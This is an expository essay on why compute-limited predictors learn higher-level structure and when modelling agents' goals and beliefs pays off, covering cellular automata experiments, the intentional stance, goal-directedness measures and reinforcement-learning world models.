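Elementary cellular automata are one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead under three of these rules. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the networks learnt quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, whose output looks random, the loss never fell and the networks learnt almost nothing. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as compute increased, and epiplexity was high.

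Each of these rules takes eight bits to write down, and the networks had the same task under each. A limit on computation therefore doesn't produce higher-level concepts by itself. The world also has to contain patterns that are useful for prediction and take little enough computation to use.

Rule 54 has such patterns. A 0 becomes 1 if either neighbour is 1, and a 1 stays 1 only if both neighbours are 0. *Complete Characterization of Structure of Rule 54* (Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh, 2014) lists four basic gliders, two that move in opposite directions at one cell per step and two that stay still. A larger structure, the glider gun, repeats every 32 steps. According to *Computation and Universality* (2013), gliders in rule 54 seldom annihilate each other, so knowing where one is now should help predict many steps ahead.

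In their main experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting rule 54 over 64 steps. A direct model outputs the final row immediately. A "looped" model first writes out intermediate rows, four steps apart, and works from each to the next. (This differs from the looped transformers described earlier, which repeat a block of layers.) Each stage is a small task because a cell's value depends on only nine cells in the row four steps earlier, whereas over 64 steps it can depend on the entire starting row.

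With little compute, the direct model gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a threshold, the looped model suddenly did better, and the total description length and the epiplexity both fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues explain that the direct model has to learn more and more kinds of glider and collision, while the looped model, once it has enough compute, can run the rule. A program that runs the rule is shorter than a catalogue of gliders and collisions, but slower to use because it takes many steps.

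This explanation fits the measurements, but the experiment measured description length and didn't test whether the direct models contain representations of gliders. The claim that they learnt gliders is therefore an inference.

Separate evidence suggests that running a rule takes a lot of sequential computation. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, trained networks on automata with five-cell neighbourhoods and tested them on rules that were not in the training data. A four-layer network predicted 96% of cells correctly in the next row, 80% when it had to skip one row, and under 75% when it had to skip two or three. When networks predicted four rows together, they needed about 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers to predict the first, second, third and fourth rows accurately. At that rate, 64 steps would take nearly 200 layers. The deepest model that Finzi and colleagues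 tried had 32, though the two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

Burtsev also gave some networks the rule as an input. They predicted almost perfectly when they skipped at most one row, but still got only about 75% of cells right when they skipped two or three. Knowing the low-level rule helped little without enough steps to apply it. These networks also didn't find a good shortcut, perhaps because each example followed a different rule, so there was no fixed set of gliders to learn.

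For the general claim, Finzi and colleagues offer a definition of emergence. Let Φ be one step of a system and Φᵏ be *k* steps, and let *T*₁ be a much tighter time limit than *T*₂. The system is emergent in their sense if, as its size grows,

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi(X) \mid X) - S_{T_2}(\Phi(X) \mid X) = \Theta(1)$$

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi^k(X) \mid X) - S_{T_2}(\Phi^k(X) \mid X) = \omega(1)$$

where *S* is epiplexity. To predict one step, both observers need programs whose lengths differ by a bounded amount. To predict many steps, the more limited observer needs a program that is longer by an amount that grows without bound. Larger boards in the Game of Life have room for more kinds of pattern, so the definition seems to fit, but Finzi and colleagues say they have not proved that it does. A proof would probably be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy the gliders. They present the rule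 54 result as evidence that some system meets the definition. It is suggestive at best, because the definition is about growth with size and the experiment used rows of a single length.

In the rule 54 experiment, the direct models learnt more structure as compute grew over most of the range, and the amount fell only once they had enough compute to run the rule. Finzi and colleagues call such a drop uncommon and expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data. Using typical scaling laws for language, they estimate that at small compute budgets epiplexity grows as compute to the power 0.19, so ten times the compute yields about 1.5 times the structure. No street-video model comes close to simulating atoms, so of two realistic models, the one with less compute should usually have the less detailed model of the street, including its pedestrians. Epiplexity does not show whether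 pedestrians lose less detail than everything else.

Which model is better also depends on which resource is limited. A model of gliders is better when steps are scarce and the program can be long, but the short program that runs the rule would be better if parameters were scarce and steps were plentiful.

An observer can also save computation by predicting less. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail and looked for a rule that the blocks obey. They found one for 240 of the 256 elementary automata, but not for the other 16, which include rule 30. Rule 146, for example, looks random, but if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which any patch of 1s shrinks. A world model trained to predict rewards can drop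 detail more freely than one trained to predict every pixel, because each wrong pixel adds to the second model's training loss.

### Causes missing from the data

Anyone who knows what to look for can see a glider in the cells, but a pedestrian's destination has to be inferred. Finzi and colleagues' second argument, which they call induction, covers hidden causes like this. It starts from an example by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a model has to predict the criminal's name near the end of a murder mystery. To do this, the model has to work out from the clues who did it. An author can choose the murderer first and then write clues to match, so predicting the book can take a skill that the author didn't need to write it.

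To test this, the researchers used Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each example began with a table of these probabilities for eight symbols, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols drawn from it. They hid the table's entries for some of the symbols. The program that generated the sequence only had to look up probabilities in the complete table. A transformer can do the same after a symbol whose entries it can see, but after any other symbol it has to estimate the probabilities from what followed that symbol earlier in the sequence.

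The transformer learnt the lookup first and the estimation later, and its final loss matched the lowest achievable by combining the two methods. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was, because the model needed both methods only in that case. This experiment is the clearest demonstration here that a model can learn, through prediction, to do something that the data's generator never does.

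A harder version applied rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, but the compute needed for training to converge grew exponentially. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the network was in effect trying every possible combination of values for the hidden cells. A compute-efficient model would be unable to infer hidden causes that take this much work, however important they were.

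The order of the data can change how much there is to infer. In chess, the final position follows mechanically from the list of moves, but recovering the moves from the final position is much harder. When Finzi and colleagues put the position first, both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were higher than with the moves first. After further training, the position-first models were also better at judging which side was ahead than the moves-first models, but did about equally well on chess puzzles. At small compute budgets the difference in epiplexity disappeared, probably because the models learnt only surface statistics that both orders share.

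Like the murderer's identity, a pedestrian's destination is a hidden cause. It comes first and shapes what follows, but never appears in the pixels. The same is true of causes that aren't agents, such as a gust of wind about to reach a tree or the weight of a suitcase. The mystery would work just as well if the reader had to infer which pipe had burst and flooded the house. A hidden cause is also not always worth inferring. If there are six equally likely suspects, knowing the murderer saves at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, on a single name in a whole book. Learning to read clues is worthwhile if it also helps to predict the rest of the book and other books.

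### Text, chess and pictures

Finzi and colleagues also compared real datasets: web text, online chess games and CIFAR-5M, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They used 5 billion tokens from each, where a token was one character of text or chess notation, or the brightness of one pixel. They trained models with up to 160 million parameters under the same compute limit. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then the pictures. The pictures contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random to these models, mainly because exact pixel values are hard to predict.

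This ranking can't show that agents are what give data structure, even though people write text and play chess. Text also contains grammar, facts and computer code, and a chess model can learn a lot about openings and piece positions without learning anything about the players. The pictures had the least structure even though many of them show animals. The datasets are also hard to compare by size, because 5 billion characters make up a large library, while 5 billion pixels make up only about 5 million tiny greyscale pictures.

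Epiplexity also depends on the form of the data. Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens at a much larger compute budget. Text again had the highest epiplexity. Converting pictures from raw pixels into a learned code raised their epiplexity considerably, probably because the model could then focus on what the pictures show. Video had less epiplexity than still pictures of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar. A world model that predicts encoded frames may therefore learn more about the contents of a street than one that predicts raw pixels, but the gain would apply to buses as much as to people.

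### What the smallest world model keeps

Epiplexity counts the bits in a program, while *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) examines how few memory states a world model can have and still predict perfectly. The paper is about simulated worlds for testing AI systems, so its "agent" is the system being tested, not something inside the simulated world. The simulation only has to give the right probabilities for what that system will observe after any sequence of actions.

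One way to shrink such a world model is to merge states that behave alike. Two states can merge if, for every action, they have the same probabilities of producing each outcome and of leading to each merged group of states. Suppose the system under test is a delivery robot, and a pedestrian is walking to either a bakery or a pharmacy, both around a corner that the robot can never pass. If her destination doesn't affect her behaviour before she turns the corner, the states for the two destinations merge, and the smaller model doesn't record which one she chose. If the robot could follow her, the model would have to keep those states separate. An efficient model therefore represents an agent's goal only as far as the goal affects what the model has to predict.

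Merging states doesn't always give the smallest model. Rosas and colleagues describe a more compact kind that allows negative "probabilities". It still predicts correctly, but nobody can sample a history of states from it, and its states are hard to interpret. Among models that use only past information, as any real-time predictor must, the smallest is the ε-transducer, which is unique. It groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions. A model that runs backwards in time is more useful for tracing a bad outcome to its origins, but not every world model can be run backwards.

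This complicates the search for agent models, because the most compact world model might predict a pedestrian perfectly without having any state that corresponds to her or her goal. The theory also requires exact predictions and puts no limit on computing steps, so it doesn't show what a model with limited compute will do.

Limited width may favour representing separate things separately, which makes a model's representations easier to read. Ten independent things with four possible states each have 4¹⁰ joint states, so storing a probability for every joint state takes about a million numbers. Storing separate probabilities for each thing takes only 30. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that this saving puts extreme pressure on large models to split their world model into parts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to processes that influence each other,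 which it calls interacting agents. Its transformers represented a separate belief about each process, and the researchers could steer each belief individually by patching activations. Such a split would let a model represent a pedestrian separately from a driver. But these "agents" need not have goals, and the same saving applies to any set of nearly independent things.

### From gliders to goals

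All of this supports the view that a predictor with limited compute benefits from representing higher-level things and hidden causes. People are higher-level things, and their intentions are hidden causes, so representing both should help with prediction. None of the experiments, however, shows that modelling agents helps more than modelling higher-level things without goals, such as gliders, whirlpools or traffic jams.

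Some higher-level patterns aren't objects. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, so far ahead that tiny differences at the start made the exact outcome unpredictable. The model still learnt useful structure, the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time.

Finzi and colleagues come closest to studying agents when they compare two ways to play chess. The perfect strategy is easy to describe, since it only has to search every line of play to the end and choose the best move, but it would take an impossible amount of computation. AlphaZero, a program that learnt chess by playing against itself, uses a network with tens of millions of parameters, although the rules of the game fit in a few hundred bytes. This shows that playing well with limited compute takes a great deal of learnt structure.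 However, AlphaZero learnt that structure to play chess, not to predict a player. The networks trained on online chess games learnt to predict players' moves, but Finzi and colleagues didn't test whether those networks represented the players' goals or skill.

The two ways to play also point to a difficulty for the claim about agents. A goal such as reaching the bus stop is short to write down, but predicting from it takes many steps, so it is more like an automaton's rule than a glider. Reasoning from a pedestrian's goal takes far less computation than simulating her atoms, but a tight enough time limit would still favour the table of habits described earlier.

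## When treating something as an agent is the cheapest way to predict it

People usually predict what a pedestrian will do from what she wants and knows, rather than from a table of habits. If she wants the bus and can see it pulling in, they expect her to run. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute. The observer assumes that the thing believes the relevant truths its experience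 has made available, and that it has the desires nearly everyone has, such as for food and comfort. The observer also starts by assuming that the thing is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate if its behaviour turns out to be less rational.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends the intentional stance as a kind of compression. He counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a description shorter than the "bit map", which lists every item. One of his examples is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars. Sending every dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer, unless the picture is so noisy that the list is as long as the picture itself. He thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behavior.

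Dennett imagines a computer built inside the Game of Life, on a board of about 10¹³ cells, that plays chess against itself. Predicting its next move from the rules of the Game of Life means updating trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. (Dennett's earlier *Intentional Systems* calls predicting an ordinary chess computer from its physics "a pointless and herculean labor".) An observer who knows which cells of the Game of Life computer stand for which pieces can avoid this computation by asking what a good player would do. This shortcut is less reliable, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, and it is also less precise. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves, which reduces uncertainty about each move by about 3.3 bits if the remaining moves are equally likely.

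Working out what a good player would do takes little compute only for a predictor that can already play. A world model can't play at the start of training, so it has to learn a way to turn goals into moves, which takes up capacity it could use for something else.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly, by a rule that gives its output for each input. They describe an "agent" by the function it optimises, and work out its behaviour from that. Each kind of description gives some probability to the moves that an observer has seen. If *M*_g is the average probability over all the agent descriptions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and *M*_d is the same for the devices, then Bayes' rule with even prior odds gives

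$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That makes 24 situations and 4²⁴ possible rules, so specifying one rule takes 48 bits. An agent's goal is one of the four balloons, so specifying the goal takes 2 bits. The agent usually makes a best move toward its balloon, but makes errors at some unknown rate.

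Orseau and colleagues drew several paths by hand and computed how well each kind of description predicted them. Converted to bits, the results were as follows (lower is better, and guessing at random costs 2 bits per step):

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
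| Changes goal on the way | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The straight path favours the agent description by odds of nearly a thousand to one. The clumsy path to the blue balloon still favours it, because the balloon is hard to reach and few rules about the cell in front would lead there. Running in circles favours the device description, and so does following a wall, although an observer might be tempted to say that the triangle "wants" to avoid walls. The score of 44 for the path that changes goal depends on a version of the agent model that allows occasional changes of goal. Without this, the agent description takes 133 bits, which is more than the device description takes.

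These comparisons favour the agents in two ways. The devices have access to only one cell, while the agents have access to the whole map. The score also ignores the computation agents need to find the best moves. Orseau and colleagues raise this second problem when they consider penalising devices for computing time. If agents were not penalised for planning, everything might look like an agent, so they suggest a handicap for agents, such as counting the length of each goal twice. A learner with limited compute has to use some of it on the planner.

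### When a planner pays for itself

Take a maze on a 20-by-20 grid in which each agent walks to a fixed destination from wherever it starts. Without any notion of goals, a predictor can store the move that an agent makes in each of the 400 cells. One of four moves takes 2 bits, so the table takes up to 800 bits per agent. The predictor could instead store the agent's destination, which takes log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits, along with a planner that finds the way from any cell to any other. Suppose that the planner takes 5,000 bits. (It also needs a map of the walls, but the world model needs one anyway.)

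For a single agent, the table takes far fewer bits than the planner. For *N* agents, the tables take 800*N* bits, and the planner with its list of destinations takes 5,000 + 8.6*N*. The tables are still smaller with six agents, at 4,800 bits against about 5,050, but the planner is smaller from the seventh agent on, when the tables take 5,600 bits and the planner about 5,060.

This result depends heavily on the 800 bits. If the maze has long corridors, a table contains long runs of the same move and compresses well. A short rule is enough to predict an agent that follows the wall on its left. Many agents also appear only once. A two-part code's total includes the moves that the model fails to predict, so an agent seen for 20 moves never adds more than 40 bits, even with no model of it.

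| What the predictor uses for each agent without a planner | Bits | Planner pays from agent number |
|---|---|---|
| A full table | 800 | 7 |
| A table with long runs of the same move | 100 | 55 |
| No model, for one walk of 20 moves | 40 | 160 |
| A rule such as "follow the wall on the left" | 20 | 441 |
| A rule such as "keep going straight" | 5 | never |

Street video is closest to the third row. Most pedestrians are strangers who cross the frame once, so the predictor can't build a table for each, though it could build one for pedestrians in general. It also has to infer their destinations as they walk. If it starts with all 400 destinations equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule after each move, its total log loss is at most 8.6 bits higher than that of a predictor given the destination from the start. Uncertainty among several destinations adds no loss while they all call for the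 same next move. In the path with a change of goal, Orseau and colleagues' model could rule out one balloon early on but couldn't identify which of the other three the triangle was heading for until much later.

Noise makes both descriptions less useful, but it affects the tables more. Suppose the agents take the best move 90% of the time and otherwise choose one of the other three at random. Knowing the best move now saves 1.37 bits per move instead of 2. A table entry takes 2 bits to store, so it gives a net saving only if the agent passes through that cell at least twice. Once the planner is in place, a destination gives a net saving after seven moves anywhere in the maze. If the agents take the best move only 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, a table entry needs 26 visits and a destination needs 111 moves. Every move provides evidence about the one destination but about only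 one of the 400 table entries. If the agents move completely at random, neither description helps.

If an agent consistently makes the same wrong turn in a particular cell, rather than erring at random, the predictor can record the exception by specifying the cell and the move, which takes about 10 bits. With 78 such exceptions, the destination and the list together take more bits than a full table. But if the exceptions have a common cause, such as a dislike of dark corridors, the predictor can store the dislike instead of the list. Agent models can become detailed in this way, as the predictor finds one regularity after another in what had looked like noise. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown has found a further pattern in Jones's errors and makes fewer, but has to work harder on each prediction.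 Either may win more money, depending on how many bets each has time to make and how much errors cost.

The planner is most useful when the maze changes. If a corridor closes and every agent finds another way round, all the tables are partly wrong, but the agents' destinations are the same, so only the new wall has to be added to the planner. If one agent hasn't learnt about the closure, the predictor can store one more bit, "thinks the corridor is open", and predict that this agent will walk to the dead end and turn back. A table could record that detour only after the agent had made it. Representing beliefs as well as goals is therefore useful to a predictor when the world changes and agents learn about the changes at different times.

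### Planning takes time

All these figures measure bits, not computing steps. To find the next move toward a destination, a simple planner searches outward from the destination one cell at a time until it reaches the agent. In a 400-cell maze with four neighbours per cell, that takes up to 1,600 checks, whereas a table takes one lookup. If the predictor doesn't know the destination and runs a separate search for each of the 400 possibilities, it needs up to 640,000 checks. Faster methods need fewer, but the planner is still slow to use despite its short description.

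A predictor with little time but plenty of memory could store the planner's answers in advance. Storing one table for each of the 400 destinations takes 320,000 bits, 64 times the length of the planner, and gives the next move in one lookup. A neural network would probably learn something between the planner and the tables, such as "head toward the destination and go round the nearest wall". Such a rule is short and fast but fails in dead ends, and a predictor short of both parameters and steps may have to accept those mistakes.

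Orseau and colleagues give AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game go, as an example of a system that strongly invites the intentional stance. AlphaGo contains a policy network that plays well without searching ahead. Describing this network mechanically means listing a huge number of weights, while its goal, to win at go, can be stated in a few words. But as with perfect play in chess, predicting moves from the goal takes a lot of computation or learnt knowledge, so a predictor with little computing time would need something much like the policy network itself. The goal also doesn't distinguish between players, since they all want to win. A predictor of go players mostly has to learn how to play, and then how well each player plays.

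A learned shortcut can still involve an agent model. The library of 400 tables is useless unless the predictor works out which destination applies, so the destination has to be somewhere in its latent state, just as it would be with a planner. A probe could find it in both. To tell them apart, a researcher could close a corridor and see whether the predicted routes change at once. A planner that reads the updated map would get this right, while a library made for the old maze would go on predicting walks through the new wall. (A shortcut learnt from thousands of different mazes might pass the test too.)

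### One mechanism for many agents

With a hundred agents in the maze, the tables take 80,000 bits, and the planner with its destinations takes about 5,900. If everything else in the maze takes 20,000 bits, switching from tables to a planner cuts the agents' share of the model from 80% to 23%, with equally good predictions. Yet the planner represents the agents' goals explicitly, which the tables don't. Anyone who measured only capacity might conclude that the more efficient predictor models agents in less detail. An efficient model can represent agents in disproportionate detail without using a disproportionate share of its capacity on them.

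Sharing a planner across agents can also justify making it more detailed. With 100 agents, an improvement that saves one bit for each agent justifies up to 100 bits of extra length. A model trained on enough people can therefore include a very detailed account of how people in general behave, even if it stores almost nothing about any one of them. This seems to be the best reason to expect detailed agent models from an efficient learner, but it also applies to things that aren't agents, since a model can reuse one account of how objects fall for every dropped suitcase, or of how branches bend for every tree. Agents have an advantage only where a shared account of goals and beliefs removes more loss for its length than those accounts do.

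### Measuring how much a goal helps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that shows how much a predictor gains by knowing a goal. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares the actual behaviour with that of an imaginary agent that chooses better actions more often, where a number *β* sets how much more often:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

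Here *π* is the behaviour, *U* the supposed goal, *d*_t the action in situation *s*_t, *π*_β the imaginary agent's behaviour and |*D*| the number of possible actions. The first logarithm is the score for predictions made from the goal, and the second is the score for a random guess. If a mouse can go left or right and always goes toward the cheese, its MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits.

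MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the units used to measure the goal and that it is zero for any goal the behaviour can't affect. They tested it on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, the score fell toward zero. When they enlarged the target area, the score for the intended goal also fell, because more ways of behaving would have reached the target, so success was weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so the goal of reaching that part predicted its moves better than the goal of reaching any part.

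*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) scores a policy by how much more likely it is under a more goal-directed method of random selection than under a less goal-directed one. In the maze, choosing an entire table at random produces any given table with probability 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. Choosing a destination at random and then planning produces the table for that destination with probability 1 in 400, if each destination has exactly one best table. The ratio is about 2⁷⁹¹, which matches the 791 bits the predictor saves by storing a destination instead of a table.

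Neither measure counts the computation that planning requires. MacDermott and colleagues compute theirs, MEG, with a planning routine that works backwards from future rewards, and they warn that this may be impractical in large environments. MEG also uses random guessing as its baseline, which is too weak to predict whether a learner will model goals. A learner will do so only if a description with goals beats the best one without them, which is the comparison Orseau and colleagues make. The MEG score also depends on what the supposed goal is about. Any fixed behaviour gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

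### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to defining agents by compression for two reasons. First, some behaviour is too simple to compress. A mouse's single choice between left and right takes one bit to record, and attributing a goal to the mouse can't shorten that. Second, things can be optimal by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is perfect for blocking the water, but it isn't trying to block it. They propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay where it is even if the pipe were wider.

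Their example is a mouse on ice that slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse goes right and gets it 70% of the time. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse finds out, it goes left. By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would go on switching on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room. The thermostat together with the people who design it is an agent. The process that trains a policy is also an agent, but the trained policy with fixed weights usually isn't, which conflicts with Orseau and colleagues' view of AlphaGo's policy network.

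The disagreement between Kenton and colleagues' test and the compression test matters less than it seems to when the question is how much compute prediction takes, because the two tests agree better as the training data become more varied. If the cheese never moves, representing the mouse's goal doesn't help a predictor, and an efficient one would just store "right". If the data include many arrangements of ice and cheese, listing the mouse's choices takes a larger table, and "goes wherever it is more likely to get the cheese" becomes a compact way to describe them. Similarly, learning people's goals would help a predictor much less with film of one unchanging street than with film of a thousand streets with roadworks and closed pavements.

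We may be able to predict even an adaptive system without attributing goals to it. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) discusses slime moulds, single-celled organisms that find the shortest route to food through a maze and switch to the next best if someone cuts it. Control theorists describe this behaviour using feedback between neighbouring stretches of the organism, and no part of their equation represents the maze or the food as a goal.

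Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised a related worry in a comment on jbkjr's post. Even if goals have predicted a system's behaviour so far, calling it an agent on that basis doesn't explain why they should predict its behaviour in new circumstances. jbkjr replied that the observer could require a model that also works in new circumstances, but agreed that building one takes further assumptions about the system's internals. A world model faces the same difficulty with pedestrians. A goal that fits every clip in the training data could still be wrong, and the error would show only when street conditions differed from those in the clips.

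### Many goals fit the same behaviour

A more basic objection is that any system's behaviour fits some combination of goal and belief. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat a system as if it believed it was in a particular world and were trying to make some success happen there at least once. They prove that every system is optimal for some pair of goal and world, and that a system is the only optimal one for some pair exactly when its behaviour is deterministic. The proof uses a contrived pair, in which the system believes that it must act exactly as it does and that any deviation will make success impossible. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore casts doubt on whether behaviour can even in principle distinguish agents from other things, which is how Orseau and colleagues try to use it.

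Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. In one of their examples, a system may already have succeeded without knowing it. There is a 90% chance that it has, in which case action A would bring a second success. If it hasn't, only action B would work. The system needs only one success, so its best choice is B. An observer who read its beliefs directly from its actions would think it was sure it had failed.

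An obvious way to handle the silly goal "do exactly this" is to penalize goals that take longer to describe. That goal has to specify the whole table, which takes up to 800 bits in the maze, while a destination takes 8.6. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't yet rank one attribution above another, and suspect an answer will come from limits on what a system can compute.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why program length alone can't determine what a person wants. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and may be irrational in any way. Many splits give the same behaviour. The person may want nothing and simply act, may want to perform exactly the actions they do perform, or may hate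 each of those actions and always choose the worst option. The shortest program for any of these is hardly longer than the shortest program for any other split, because it can first compute the behaviour in the most compact way and then relabel the result. In the maze, the silly goal therefore doesn't have to take 800 bits. A program can contain the planner and the destination, use them to fill in the table, and declare the table to be the goal.

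Reversing both the goal and the quality of planning in a sensible account leaves its predictions unchanged. "Wants to reach the bakery and plans well" and "wants to avoid the bakery and plans as badly as possible" predict the same walk, and the two descriptions are almost equally long. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always runs toward it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the account most people would find reasonable is probably more complicated than the degenerate ones, since it has to specify every human bias and its strength. People generally agree about each other's goals anyway, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

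None of this makes prediction harder. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer can predict the person's actions perfectly. A compute-efficient world model can therefore get the full predictive benefit of representing a planner and a destination, even if no fact settles which label is right. The ambiguity is a problem for researchers who want to check whether a model has learnt a person's *true* goals. Dennett argues that two accounts of the same person could predict equally well over the long run but disagree about a crucial decision, with no deeper fact about which was correct. Two equally good world models might then represent different goals for the same pedestrian.

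Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, narrow the choice by considering the system's internal states as well as its behaviour. Under their test, an observer must be able to assign a belief to each internal state so that new information always moves the system to a state whose belief is the correct Bayesian update. The system's actions must also be the best ones given those beliefs. The beliefs may be false, as long as they change consistently. This test can't be applied to a pedestrian from camera footage, because the footage doesn't show her brain states. But researchers could adapt it to a world model by reading out the belief that the model seems to attribute to her at each moment and checking that this belief changes when she sees the car, and not when the car is visible only to the camera.

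## What world models in reinforcement learning keep and discard

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Researchers usually call this program the agent, but "learner" avoids confusion with the people and opponents it may have to model. Many learners also train a world model and use it to predict what actions would do without taking them, which reduces the real experience they need. Because the environments are mostly games and simulators, researchers know the true position of everything in the scene and can check which positions the latent state encodes. The results depend mainly on whether the model has to reproduce the image, predict its own next latent state, or predict only rewards.

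In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a program to drive a car round random tracks seen from above. One network learnt to compress each frame into a short vector from which it could rebuild the frame, and another learnt to predict the next vector. Only the controller, which had 867 parameters, learnt from the reward for driving over road tiles, so the other two networks had no information about which parts of a frame mattered. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that their compression network reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of a shooting game but missed road tiles that mattered for driving. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) had a similar problem when they predicted the frames of Atari games. Very small but important objects, such as bullets, tended to disappear from the predicted frames.

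*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) removed the loss for predicting frames and trained a driver and a world model together to drive well. The driver saw the road only some of the time and relied on the world model in between. The world model learnt to predict upcoming turns and small movements of the car relative to the track. These early failures and successes show how much the training objective affects what a world model learns, though none of them involved agents in particular.

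### Three training objectives

DreamerV3, a widely used world model, learns by reconstruction. Apart from a term for whether the episode continues, its loss at each step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(o_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here *o*ₜ is the frame and *r*ₜ is the reward. The latent state *s*ₜ consists of a summary of the past, *h*ₜ, and a part, *z*ₜ, that the encoder adds after receiving the frame. The last term penalises information in *z*ₜ that was not predicted from *h*ₜ.

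The encoder receives the frame that the decoder must rebuild, so the image term trains the model to compress frames, which is the case that reverse water-filling describes. Storing the exact position of every leaf can lower the total loss, even if nobody could have predicted it, as long as the image term falls by more than the last term rises. As in the driving models described earlier, large objects also have more influence than small ones.

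A second family of models predicts in latent space and never rebuilds the image. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small model of this kind from 2026, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

where *z*ₜ₊₁ is the encoder's latent state for the next frame and *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ is the model's prediction of it from recent latent states and actions. Without the regulariser *L*_reg, the encoder could map every frame to the same vector and the error would be zero. The regulariser makes the latent states vary in every direction, but it doesn't determine which features of the scene they vary with.

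The remaining objective ignores the frame entirely. MuZero, which learnt go, chess, shogi and Atari games, trains its model to predict only what planning needs, such as rewards and the value of a position (the total reward the learner can expect from there). The idea behind this is value equivalence. A model is good enough if, for every action and for the values *v* that the planner uses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{world}}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

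where *s'* is the next state and *γ* discounts later rewards. Some models mix objectives. TD-MPC2, for example, combines latent prediction with the prediction of reward and value.

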